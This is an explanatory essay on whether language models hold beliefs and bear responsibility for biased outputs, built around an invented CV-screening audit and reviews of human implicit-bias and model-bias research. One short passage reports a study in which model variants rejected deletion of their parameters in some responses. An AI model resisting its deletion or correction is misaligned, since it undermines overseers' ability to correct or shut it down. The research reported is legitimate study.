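# Can AI systems act on beliefs and be held responsible for their biases?

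## Background: language models, biased outputs and the questions to decide

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots, writing aids and some of the software employers use to screen job applications run on such models. Researchers have repeatedly found that the models' outputs differ by race or gender, including when the inputs differed only in a name. Philosophers disagree about whether a model that treats two groups differently has a belief about them, and about whether it makes sense to hold the model responsible, as one might a prejudiced recruiter.

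### The two CVs

Take an invented case. A firm uses a language model to screen applicants, and an auditor wants to check it. She writes 1,000 pairs of CVs. The two CVs in a pair are identical down to the last job title, except that one carries a name typical of group A and the other a name typical of group B. She submits each CV on its own, in a fresh run, so the model never has both members of a pair before it. The model recommends an interview for 52% of the A-named CVs and 46% of the B-named ones. Pair by pair, the results look like this:

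| | B-named CV recommended | B-named CV not recommended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A-named CV recommended | 430 | 90 |
| A-named CV not recommended | 30 | 450 |

Both CVs got the same answer in 880 pairs. In the other 120, the A-named CV got the better answer 90 times. This is a paired test, which compares decisions on two inputs that differ only in the attribute under study.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a real audit of fourteen models, using 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants for real US job postings. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured the White-coded names by 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of at most 3.01 points in favour of Black-coded names. The six-point gap in the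 invented case is therefore fairly large, though one model in the same audit favoured women over men by 5.80 points.

The auditor's table raises several questions, most of which depend on the answers to earlier ones. The first is what it takes for a person to override a bias, since people also make biased decisions, often while sincerely denying any bias. To override a biased response is to stop it and replace it with another because it conflicts with a standard the person accepts. The second question is whether the gap establishes that the model is biased. If it does, is the bias a belief? To believe something is, roughly, to take it to be true and to be ready to think and behave accordingly. Does the model act on the belief? To act is to do something for a reason, so a roof tile that falls on a passer-by does not act. Could the model have noticed the bias and overridden it? Who is responsible: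 the system itself, the developer who built it, the deployer who used it on applicants, or the recruiter who relied on it? To be responsible for something is to be open to a fair demand for an explanation or a remedy. Finally, how can anyone correct the bias and check that the correction worked?

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections that each have a number called a weight. The weights make up nearly all of the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe this training in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly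 so that the network would give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over a corpus that often contains trillions of words.

Nobody writes a rule about names into such a network. But Rudolph, Shech and Tamir point out in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering* that the method makes it hard to control which habits of language the network picks up, and that it can learn a social bias from the text in the same way it learns an idiom. If A-type names appear more often near words for competence or senior posts, the parameters may come to reflect that pattern along with grammar and geography.

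The model from this first stage continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Developers therefore add post-training, further training meant to make the model helpful and acceptable. They typically train it on curated examples of requests and good replies, then on replies that people have ranked. Post-training can weaken a pattern from the first stage, but it may also overshoot. Gao and colleagues suggest that overshooting is why the gap changed sign after 2023. This hypothesis fits their results, but their audit compared finished models without examining how they were trained.

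In use, the model receives a context: all the text it has before it when it produces its next words. For the hiring tool that means the firm's instructions, the job advert and one CV. The network turns the context into a probability for each possible next token,

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

and a separate step picks one. The program adds the chosen token to the context and runs the calculation again, token after token, until the answer is complete.

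The program usually picks each token by sampling, which means drawing one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token. Suppose the firm's instructions require a one-word answer, and for one pair of CVs the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 with the A name and 0.49 with the B name, with "no" taking the rest. At temperature zero, the A-named applicant always gets the interview and the B-named applicant never does. With sampling in proportion to the probabilities, the two CVs get different answers about half the time, but almost entirely by chance, since the same CV submitted twice would get different answers about as often. The same small difference inside the network can therefore look like total exclusion or almost no bias, depending on a setting that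 is not one of the model's parameters.

Many recent models also write a reasoning trace before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes "reasoning systems" that use extra computing power for intermediate steps before the final answer. The trace becomes part of the context, so the final "yes" or "no" depends partly on it. A trace about a B-named applicant might cover a thin employment record without mentioning the name, which leaves open whether the name affected the answer. The audit by Gao and colleagues cannot settle this because they required one-word answers and switched off hidden reasoning in the models that had it.

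### What stays fixed and what changes

Ordinary use doesn't change the parameters, so the same ones process the first CV and the two-thousandth. Nothing passes from one run to the next unless the surrounding software copies it into the new context. During a run, the context and the network's store of internal activity both grow with every token.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, illustrate how much that second item holds. At each token the network saves sets of numbers for use at later tokens. A mechanism called attention then draws information from these earlier positions according to its relevance. In Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than the leading models, the calculation at token 101 uses 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this activity relates to words the model has not yet produced.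 When researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", an internal pattern for "rabbit" became active before the model had produced any of the line, and it then steered the line towards that ending. A run can thus have short-lived states of its own that nobody could identify from the transcript.

The question "can the model change its mind?" therefore has two answers, one for a single run and one for the model's parameters. If a recruiter types "ignore the applicant's name" halfway through a run, this changes the context and may change the recommendation. The next run, without that sentence, starts from the same parameters and the same tendencies. A lasting change in the parameters takes more training, which produces a new version. In the audit, OpenAI's models went from favouring White-coded names by 2.12 points (GPT-3.5-turbo) to favouring Black-coded names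 by 0.61 points (GPT-4o-mini), and then to no significant gap (GPT-5.4-mini). Whether one AI lost its bias or three AIs differed in bias depends on what "the AI" refers to.

### Four things "the AI" can mean

"AI system" can mean the parameters, an instance (one run of the model on one context), a persona (the character the model presents, shaped by training and instructions) or the whole deployed product. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six framings of an AI self, including the collective of running copies and the lineage of successive versions. The four meanings above are enough for the CV case, where who, if anyone, believes that A-named applicants are better already depends on which meaning is used.

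One strong reason to attribute mental states to the parameters is that all 2,000 recommendations came from them, so the pattern of 52% against 46% belongs to them in a way it doesn't belong to any single run. The philosopher David Chalmers nevertheless rejects the model as the bearer of mental states. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he argues that a model in this sense is an abstract mathematical function, that it does not change during a conversation, and that its behavior varies too much across contexts to fit one coherent character. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, goes further and calls it a category mistake to credit the bare model with knowledge of the world. He argues that it captures which words tend to follow which, and contains knowledge only as an encyclopedia does. Millière and Buckner warn against a similar inference, which they call the redescription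 fallacy. The fact that training rewarded token prediction does not imply that the trained system does nothing else. This weakens part of Shanahan's case, but not his point that the bare model has nothing outside the text against which to check its words.

An instance is a more natural candidate for something that could form a belief and then drop it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people talk to a virtual entity bound to a conversation thread, with "quasi-beliefs" of its own. Beckmann and Butlin also find the instance a more promising candidate than the hardware, because one conversation may move between data centres and one chip serves many conversations at once. They disagree with Chalmers about conversations in which the software switches to a different model midway. Chalmers thinks the same individual continues, while they think a new one begins,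 because the new model cannot use the old one's stored activity and has to build its own from the transcript. The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything except the transcript and the parameters persists from one token to the next, and Beckmann and Butlin cite the 64,000 links in reply.

On this view, oddly, none of the 2,000 instances in the auditor's CV test favoured one applicant over another, because each dealt with a single applicant and then ended. At most, some instances contained a state like "this applicant is a little weak". The unequal treatment of A-named and B-named applicants shows up only when someone combines the results of all the runs.

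The persona includes the views the system professes. Gao and colleagues instructed each model to act as a hiring manager, and a firm might ask for a fair-minded recruitment assistant. If someone asks that assistant whether names should count, it will very probably say no, whatever the results from the 1,000 pairs. Beckmann and Butlin cite some evidence against the view that a persona merely hides the opinions held in a model's parameters. In work by Lampinen and colleagues, the internal signal that marks a claim as true or false shifted with the persona. If the finding holds up, there may be no single underlying opinion for a persona to hide.

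Asking the system which of these things it is gives only weak evidence, because training can easily shift its answer. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports that agents could keep working in an apparently appropriate way while identifying themselves as the underlying assistant and no longer as the persona their deployer had given them, though the experiments covered only one model family and one deployment set-up. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers trained variants of five models on different definitions of "you". Variants that learned to count their tools, access and memory as part of themselves rejected the deletion of their parameters in 19 to 70% of responses. In four of the five models, they did so less often than variants that learned to identify with the parameters.

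The remaining possibility is the product, such as Shanahan's example of a question-answering program. It places a hidden passage in front of every query, a sample dialogue with "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent", so that the most likely continuation is a helpful reply. Shanahan thinks the idea that such a whole system has beliefs at least makes sense, although he denies that a simple one has any. In the CV example, suppose the firm's instructions tell the model to prefer applicants who will fit in with the present team, and the software supplies a staff list on which nearly every name is an A name. The gap might then come from the instructions and the list, and the same parameters might show no gap in another firm's product.

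We need to identify the individual involved to assign responsibility, just as we do to attribute beliefs. As Beckmann and Butlin note, we hold individuals responsible for what they did and not for what others did. If an instance ends after producing one word, it no longer exists to be held responsible for that word.

### Three senses of bias

"Bias" is ambiguous as well. Rudolph and colleagues start from the philosopher Thomas Kelly's view that bias involves "a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness". The kind of bias therefore depends on the norm, and we need to distinguish three senses of the word to discuss the CVs.

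Statisticians use "bias" to mean systematic error, where an estimate differs on average from the true value. The hiring tool would be biased in this sense if, for example, it rated B-named applicants lower than their later work deserved. The auditor's test cannot measure this directly because her applicants are fictitious and have no later work to compare with their ratings.

A stereotyped association links a group with a trait or a role. Rudolph and colleagues quote output from an early model, GPT-2, which continued "The man worked as" with "a car salesman" and "The woman worked as" with "a prostitute". Training can make such associations stronger than they were in the data. In one collection of images, cooking was over 33% more likely to involve women than men, and a model trained on it raised the disparity to 68%.

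Unjustified difference in treatment concerns what happens to people, and the norm it violates is moral or legal. It can occur even when the generalisation behind it is true. Rudolph and colleagues imagine Bob, who leaves Jan out of a basketball team because women are on average shorter than men. The generalisation is true and likely to remain so, but Jan may still be an excellent player whom Bob has wronged. Other generalisations are true only under present conditions, such as a gender gap in school mathematics that would close if sexist practices ended. These are a poor basis for judging anyone whose conditions differ.

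A system can be biased in one sense and not in another. A model may link "nurse" with "she" and still recommend men and women for nursing posts at equal rates. A tool that overrates every applicant by the same amount makes a systematic error but favours no group. The later models that Gao and colleagues tested treated applicants unequally, but in the opposite direction to the one usually found in field experiments with human employers, so an old stereotype is unlikely to explain their behaviour. A difference in outputs between groups is compatible with any of these kinds of bias, and outside a paired test it may reflect only a difference in qualifications.

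Poibeau, in *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models*, adds that the norm is itself disputed. It varies with culture and ideology, so he thinks no correction of a model is neutral. This is a serious problem for a chatbot that talks about religion or politics. It matters less for two CVs that differ only in the name, because hardly anyone would defend basing the decision on the name.

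The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, whose scheme Rudolph and colleagues adapt, divides a biased episode into four steps. For the CVs, the steps would be that this applicant has a B name, that people with B names make weaker employees, that this applicant would make a weaker employee, and that the applicant should not get an interview. The auditor chose the name and recorded the recommendation, so she has evidence of the first and last steps. Her table does not show whether anything in the system corresponds to the middle two, which are the steps that would make the bias a belief.

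## What it takes for a person to override a bias

Those two middle steps are just as hard to find in a person. Suppose a human recruiter had screened the auditor's 2,000 CVs over several weeks, without ever comparing the two CVs in a pair, and her decisions had produced the same table. She sincerely says that A-named and B-named applicants are equally able. Her record would not be unusual. *Am I A Racist?*, a philosophical paper on implicit bias, cites studies in which employers invited fewer minority applicants to interviews even though only the names on the CVs differed.

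The recruiter would probably have a reason for every rejection. In *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, Levy describes hiring experiments in which people picked a man over a woman and gave his qualifications as the reason. When the experimenters swapped the two sets of qualifications, people still picked the man, now citing the qualifications that had not been enough for the woman. They may have believed the reasons they gave, but the qualifications can't have decided their choice.

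A person's bias is explicit if it shows when they are asked directly about a group, and implicit if it shows only in indirect tests or in their decisions. The recruiter has no explicit bias against B-named applicants, but her decisions are evidence of an implicit one.

### The Implicit Association Test

The best-known indirect test is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task. Names and words appear on a screen one at a time. In one round, the recruiter presses the left key for an A name or a pleasant word and the right key for a B name or an unpleasant word. In another round, the pairings are swapped, so B names share a key with pleasant words. If she is faster and makes fewer mistakes in the first round, researchers conclude that she associates the A group with good things more easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) cites a review of over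 700,000 people who took the race version. More than 70% of the white participants found it easier to pair white faces with positive words and black faces with negative ones than the reverse. Researchers have since adapted the test for language models.

The test avoids asking the recruiter for an opinion that she might misreport, but a high score can come from a strong bias or from a weak ability to override an ordinary one. For example, older people tend to show more bias on the race test than younger people. Their preferences may be stronger, or they may be worse at holding back a first response. One statistical model splits performance into four processes: the association itself, the ability to work out the correct answer, the ability to overcome the association, and general habits such as favouring the right-hand key.

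Scores are also unstable. Spaulding (2021) notes in *Beliefs and biases* that the same person's association may come out as slight, moderate or strong on different occasions, and that different tests of what should be the same bias correlate only weakly. The philosopher Edouard Machery concludes that the tests do not measure a single attitude. Measurement error may explain part of the instability, since better methods have sometimes made the scores steadier.

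Psychologists also dispute how well the scores predict behaviour. For individuals, the correlations with discriminatory behaviour are small to medium. Average scores for regions or countries are much more stable and are strongly associated with discrimination in those places. The psychologist Keith Payne and his colleagues compare this to the wave that spectators make at a baseball game, where a person's seat predicts when she will stand up better than her feelings about the wave do. They argue that the scores mostly reflect what people's surroundings bring to mind. If so, the recruiter's score is weak evidence about her in particular. Her decisions on the paired CVs are better evidence of how she treats applicants.

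### Is the bias a belief?

Spaulding sees three advantages in treating implicit biases as beliefs. If the recruiter believes that B-named applicants are weaker, we can call the belief irrational, use it to predict what she will do, and perhaps argue her out of it. Most of the debate is about whether implicit biases respond to evidence as beliefs should.

*Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) starts with the example of a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. Visitors would not step onto it unless they were certain it would hold, yet some of them cling to the sides. Gendler calls the state that makes them cling an alief. It is a cluster of a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, linked by association and triggered by something in the person or the surroundings. On the walkway, the cluster is roughly a long drop, fear and an urge to retreat. For the recruiter,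 it might be a B name, slight unease and an urge to reach for the next CV. More proof that the glass is safe would not help the visitors, because they are already certain that it is. Gendler's later work adds that aliefs change when habits change, rather than in response to evidence as beliefs do.

Schwitzgebel argues in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that this distinction is too sharp. Habits can respond to evidence. Someone who starts using a new car park, for example, soon turns the right way on leaving the office, sometimes from the first day. Sincere opinions often resist evidence, especially when they are tied to a person's politics. Kwong (2012) adds in *Resisting Aliefs* that ordinary beliefs and desires can explain many of Gendler's cases without positing a new kind of mental state.

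The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that implicit biases are beliefs, because they take part in reasoning. For example, people will pay extra for a sweater that a celebrity has worn, but they offer less if someone has washed it since. If they were merely associating, they should offer more, because people associate laundering with pleasant things. The lower price makes sense if they infer, without noticing, that washing removes whatever the celebrity left behind. Mandelbaum also defends a theory, inspired by Spinoza, that people believe an idea as soon as they entertain it and can reject it only afterwards. On this theory, nobody can consider the claim that dogs are made of paper without believing it. A recruiter who rejects a stereotype she has often heard would also have acquired the belief, and could hold it alongside her rejection. The theory's main drawback is that it stretches the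 ordinary notion of belief a long way.

There is also evidence that implicit attitudes don't change in response to facts that would normally change a person's beliefs. *Am I A Racist?* describes an experiment by Gregg, Seibt and Banaji, who told participants about two invented groups, one that mostly did good things and one that mostly did bad things. The researchers then told some participants that the descriptions had been swapped by mistake. These participants reversed their explicit attitudes but not their implicit ones.

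Levy therefore puts implicit attitudes somewhere between associations and beliefs. He calls them patchy endorsements because they represent the world as being a certain way but enter into only some inferences and respond to only some evidence. He relies partly on an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues. An experimenter poured sugar into two bottles in front of each participant, who then put the label "sucrose, table sugar" on one and "not sodium cyanide, not poison" on the other. Participants were reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened with sugar from the second bottle, as if the word "not" had made no difference.

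Gendler uses the same experiment as evidence of alief, and Mandelbaum cites it in support of his belief view, so it can hardly settle the question. Levy's own position has a problem because patchiness is a matter of degree. Many ordinary beliefs are patchy too, such as a parent's belief that her children are the cleverest around or a superstition about ladders. To keep the two categories apart, Levy needs a clear gap between the least responsive beliefs and the most responsive implicit attitudes, and it is doubtful that there is one.

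Byrd (2019), in *What we can and cant infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, concludes that implicit bias seems to be associative, although reflection may still play a part in it. Some philosophers have reasoned that if argument or instruction changes a biased response, the response cannot rest on association. Byrd finds both philosophical and empirical problems with this reasoning.

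Schwitzgebel thinks it is a mistake to demand a yes or a no. He imagines Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet her black students never look bright to her. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to say, infer, feel and expect certain things. Juliet has only some of the dispositions that go with believing in equality, so she is in between believing it and not believing it. He compares her to a computer that runs well but crashes after a print job. Calling the computer simply stable or simply unstable would be misleading, and it is more useful to say when it crashes. Similarly, we can tell a colleague who wants to know what the recruiter will say in a debate that she believes in equality, but an applicant with a B name needs a different answer.

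Schwitzgebel's description fits the recruiter well but may not explain her decisions. If we attribute a disposition to her because she rates B-named CVs lower, citing that disposition to explain the low ratings is circular. She could accept the description in full and still not know what to change.

Spaulding criticises both camps in the debate over whether biases are beliefs for trying to answer that question before establishing what the biases represent. Those who deny that biases are beliefs underestimate how complicated the relation between belief and evidence is. Those who say they are beliefs often define belief so loosely that it is no longer connected to rationality and action, though that connection was the reason for wanting a belief view.

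Spaulding distinguishes three kinds of link a recruiter might make between B-named people and poor work. The link might be merely salient, meaning that poor work comes to mind when the recruiter sees a B name. It might be statistical, in which case the recruiter takes poor work to be more common in the B group. Or it might be causal and explanatory, in which case the recruiter thinks something about B-named people makes them work badly. Figures showing equal performance should weaken a statistical bias but might do little to a causal one, because the recruiter could explain them away, for instance by supposing that B-named employees get easier tasks. A merely salient link could come and go with small changes in the recruiter's surroundings, and Spaulding thinks it is unlikely to count as a belief. She acknowledges that existing tests were not designed to distinguish the three, so her proposal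 mostly shows what researchers would have to find out.

All these accounts assume that something in the recruiter's mind links the B group with something bad. Gabbrielle Johnson denies that this is necessary. She calls a bias truly implicit when a person behaves as if she had a belief with biased content but has no such state, conscious or unconscious. Suppose the recruiter loses a little patience whenever she meets a name she can't pronounce, and reads the rest of that CV less generously. If most B names are unfamiliar to her, unfamiliarity serves as a proxy for the B group, and B-named applicants will do worse even if she has no view about the group.

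An auditor would have trouble recognising such a bias because, from the outside, it could look exactly like an unconscious belief that resists evidence. There is also nothing to refute by argument, since the recruiter already agrees that B-named applicants are as good as anyone. She could still learn to slow down at unfamiliar names, which would help whichever account of her bias is right.

### How an override works

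The philosopher Keith Frankish explains how someone might override a bias even if it is a belief. In *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias*, he describes Jo, who sincerely says that black people are no less trustworthy than white people but consistently behaves as if they were less trustworthy.

On one natural reading, she has two beliefs, an unconscious one that guides her unreflective behaviour and a conscious one that guides her plans. With effort, she can use the conscious belief to correct the unconscious one.

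Frankish doubts this comforting picture because there may be no conscious beliefs. On a view he takes from the philosopher Peter Carruthers, all belief is unconscious, and what we call conscious thoughts are only sensory images, such as sentences we say to ourselves. If so, Jo may have no unbiased belief to correct the biased one.

Jo can still override her bias. When she tells herself that black people are no less trustworthy, she commits to upholding that claim and acting on it. She now believes she has made this commitment, and she wants to keep her commitments. Suppose she has to choose between two equally recommended builders, Peter, who is white, and Paul, who is black. Her biased belief and her reasonable wish for a trustworthy builder push her towards Peter, while her commitment pushes her towards an impartial method such as tossing a coin. She will toss the coin only if her desire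 to keep the commitment is stronger than the desire behind the biased choice. Frankish identifies such commitments with principles, and the desire to keep them with willpower.

If his account is right, reminding people why they made the commitment should reduce their bias, and encouraging them to trust their gut feelings should increase it. He reports no test of this. He also says little about how Jo notices, during an ordinary day, that her commitment applies to what she is doing.

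The psychologist Margo Monteith addressed that problem in *Self-Regulation of Prejudiced Responses* (1993) and later work. In her model, a person first responds in a biased way and realises that the response conflicts with her own standards. She feels guilty, pauses, and looks back at the situation in which she responded. The features of it that she picks out become warning cues. When she meets one again, she slows down and can respond differently. If the auditor showed our recruiter that she had marked down a good CV with an unfamiliar name, the next unfamiliar name might make her stop and reread the CV.

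Together, Frankish's account and Monteith's model suggest five conditions for a full override:

1. An accepted standard: the recruiter holds that names should not count, and is motivated to act accordingly.
2. Detection: she notices that her response conflicts with the standard.
3. Inhibition: she stops the response before it settles the decision.
4. Replacement: she puts a response in its place that the standard supports.
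5. Retention: what she has learned is still available, and still affects her, on the next occasion.

Bias is especially hard to detect in the CV case. The recruiter never compared two matching CVs, so each rejection may have looked reasonable to her. To notice the bias, she needs either a record of many decisions or a cue, such as the unfamiliar name, that alerts her to possible bias while she is making a decision.

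Many philosophers dismiss direct control over implicit bias, partly because of the rebound effect, in which a thought that someone tries to suppress comes back more strongly. *Probing the Unorthodox* argues that this effect does not rule out direct control and defends a moderate form of it. Levy thinks that trying to compensate for one's own biases can make things worse. He prefers to remove the information that triggers them, as orchestras did when they put a screen in front of auditioning musicians and went on to hire many more women. A firm could likewise delete names from CVs, so that recruiters would have no biased response to override.

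A replacement can go wrong too. When Schwitzgebel's Juliet tries to interpret her black students' comments generously, she sometimes becomes condescending. Jo's coin toss is fair between two equally good builders but would be a poor way to choose between unequal ones. If the recruiter added marks to every B-named CV, she might create a gap in the other direction. She would do better to reread each CV against the job's requirements.

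### What "conscious" adds

People often describe implicit bias as unconscious, but "conscious" has two senses. Information is conscious in the access sense if a person can report it and use it in reasoning. A state is conscious in the phenomenal sense if being in it feels like something. Pain is normally conscious in both senses, while a person may be able to recall and use a phone number without feeling much.

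People are often conscious of their implicit biases in the access sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes studies in which Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their own scores on the Implicit Association Test. Participants predicted well regardless of how the researchers described the test or how much experience participants had with it, and general beliefs about how other people score did not explain their accuracy. In other experiments, participants who thought the researchers could detect false answers gave reports closer to their implicit scores. It remains unclear whether people know about these biases by introspection or by inferring them from their own behaviour.

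According to the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues, people are typically unaware of where a bias came from and what it affects. The recruiter may know that she feels slightly cooler towards B names without realising that anyone has lost an interview because of it. She needs to know about the lost interview to detect the conflict with her standard.

Override requires access, because the recruiter cannot compare her response with her standard unless information about both is available to her. The five conditions do not by themselves require felt experience. Monteith's model includes guilt, and in people the feeling of guilt may produce the pause and fix the cue in memory. But the definition of override includes only the pause and the changed response, which leaves open whether something other than a feeling could produce them.

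However, access to a bias is not enough to override it. Juliet might know all about her bias, want to change and still react in the same way, because nobody can monitor themselves all the time.

### Does the change last?

Brief exercises can change people's scores on tests of implicit bias, but the effect tends to fade quickly. *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (Lai et al., 2016) tested nine interventions on 6,321 participants in two studies. All nine reduced implicit racial preferences immediately, but none still had an effect several hours to several days later.

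Spaulding doubts that this counts against the belief view. Many of the exercises researchers have tried, such as vividly imagining someone who defies a stereotype, give a person no evidence about what a group is generally like, so they shouldn't change a belief. The return to earlier scores might therefore show that a bias resists irrelevant information, as a stable belief should.

Patricia Devine and colleagues tried a longer approach in *Long-Term Reduction in Implicit Race Bias* (2012). They treated bias as a habit that people can break if they are aware of it, motivated to change and willing to practise. In a 12-week study of 91 non-Black students, one group learned how implicit bias works and practised five strategies, including replacing stereotyped responses, taking another person's perspective and seeking more contact with Black people. The group's implicit bias scores fell, and were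 still lower than the control group's eight weeks after the training.

A larger follow-up did not reproduce that difference. Patrick Forscher and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Prejudice Habit*, gave the training to part of a sample of 292 people and measured everyone repeatedly over two weeks. Implicit bias fell in both the trained group and the control group, so the training does not explain the drop. The trained participants did become more concerned about discrimination and more inclined to label biases as wrong. When the researchers contacted some of the participants again two years later, the trained ones were more likely to object on a public website to an essay that endorsed racial stereotyping. This is some evidence that the training strengthened people's standards and their ability to detect bias in others, but not that they had stopped their own biased responses.

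Changing a person's surroundings may have longer-lasting effects than exercises do. Levy mentions evidence that students who take classes taught mostly by women show lasting changes in implicit attitudes. Classes with a famous woman professor do not seem to help, perhaps because students treat her as an exception. A recruiter who worked every day with capable B-named colleagues might change in a similar way without deciding to.

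The broadest evidence comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (2019), in which Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures could change implicit scores, but the effects were often weak (less than 0.3 of a standard deviation). Most of the studies used a single short session and measured only immediate change, so they provide little evidence on whether changes last. The effects on behaviour were generally trivial, and changes in implicit scores did not account for changes in behaviour. A recruiter whose IAT score improved after training might still favour A-named applicants as much as before, and the auditor would have to repeat the paired test to find out.

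## How to establish that a language model is biased

An auditor can test a language model for bias much as psychologists test people. She asks it directly about different groups, tests which words it links with them, and compares its decisions on inputs that differ only in the group. She then checks whether any difference in its decisions is larger than chance would produce. Asking directly is the easiest step, but unbiased answers are weak evidence that the model is unbiased, because it can give them and still treat the groups differently.

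### Asking directly

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first tried three standard bias tests on OpenAI's GPT-4. One consists of questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, didn't work hard enough to keep their job. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" on 98% of these questions. In the other two tests, it wrote about different social groups in a similar tone and treated them almost alike in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

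In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) described a situation to a model, such as an uncertain flood warning, and added that someone had decided to evacuate. The model then had to pick the person's most likely gender from a list that included "unknown". The researchers tested four situations for bias by gender, race and political ideology, making 12 cases. GPT-4o showed significant bias in only one, picking "politically liberal" in all 500 runs of the situation about joining a protest against safety advice.

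Questions like these are easy to recognise as questions about bias. *What's Not Said Still Hurts* (Pan, Raj and colleagues, 2025) found that six models had become good at avoiding bias when a test openly linked a group to a biased term, but still reinforced biases when the test embedded the biased idea in a realistic description.

### Testing associations

Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test for models whose internal workings they couldn't inspect. In one version, the prompt lists 14 school subjects in random order and asks the model to write "girl" or "boy" after each. The score adds two proportions and subtracts 1:

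score = (humanities subjects given to "girl" ÷ all subjects given to "girl") + (science subjects given to "boy" ÷ all subjects given to "boy") − 1

In one reply, GPT-4 put "girl" after five humanities subjects, including literature and music, and after biology and chemistry. It put "boy" after five sciences, including physics and engineering, and after philosophy and history. Five of the seven subjects paired with each word fit the stereotype, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A completely stereotypical reply scores 1, an even split 0, and a completely reversed reply −1.

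A single reply like this is weak evidence. Assigning the 14 subjects at random, seven to each word, would produce a score of 0.43 or more about one time in seven. Bai and colleagues used 33,600 prompts covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They tested eight models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, and the larger models tended to score higher. In one reply about race, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black".

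One objection is that the test may measure only which words tend to occur together in the training text. A model that treated everyone fairly would still need to know that people have often linked engineering with boys, if only to recognise the stereotype. The model also can't answer "neither" without breaking the prompt's instructions.

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) gives this objection some support. It tested seven models on Dutch street slang that borrows words from the languages of several migrant communities. The models had to match slang words and their standard Dutch equivalents with names typical of people with or without a migration background. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Qwen3-30B scored 0.05. The slang developed among migrant communities, so a high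 score partly reflects accurate knowledge of Dutch society.

The researchers also gave the word test to 40 Dutch speakers, who averaged 0.84. In 100 of their 160 tests, they sorted every word in the stereotypical way. They had probably noticed the two categories and sorted the words deliberately, whereas the Implicit Association Test records quick reactions. Oldenhof and colleagues therefore think the word test is better described as indirect than as implicit. Bai and colleagues also warn against comparing models' scores with human ones, and recommend the test as a first indicator of a problem. A high score gives an auditor a reason to examine a model's decisions, but it doesn't show that the model would deny anyone an interview.

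### Testing decisions

Bai and colleagues designed a matching decision test for each stereotype. For example, they asked GPT-4 to write short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. It was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial post. The eight models again showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, although the effects were weaker and more variable than in the word test.

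GPT-4 seems to show more bias when it has to choose between two people. It showed less when the researchers gave it one person at a time and asked for a yes or no. This may help explain why Gao and colleagues, who also showed models one applicant at a time, found mostly small gaps, though the two studies used largely different models. It also suggests that the auditor in our example could see a larger gap if the firm's tool ranked applicants side by side.

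The candidates in these decision tests weren't identical, because the model wrote their profiles. It could give the white candidate more leadership experience and then sensibly recommend him for the executive post. That would still be a bias, but the auditor would need to look for it in the profiles.

The same problem affects *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical decisions that tested ten models between May and July 2025: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two DeepSeek models and six sizes of Qwen3. In one task, GPT-4o invented a white patient called John and a Black patient called Marcus, and then had to say which was more likely to follow medical advice. It chose John, citing a distrust that it had itself invented for Marcus. Across 24 sets of stereotypes, the average word-test score was 0.38, and 66.4% of the valid decisions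 followed the stereotype, compared with 50% for an unbiased model.

Some of what Jia and colleagues counted as bias is open to dispute. They gave GPT-4o a score of 0.98 for linking words like "effective" and "scientific" with Western medicine and words like "superstitious" with traditional Chinese medicine. Whether that is a bias depends on the evidence for the treatments, which a word test can't assess.

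Their results also show that the word test is a poor substitute for testing decisions. On stereotypes about education, occupation and health insurance, the models had a high average word score (0.56) but showed little bias in their decisions (0.12, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is completely stereotypical). For religion, the word score (0.18) was lower than the decision score (0.40).

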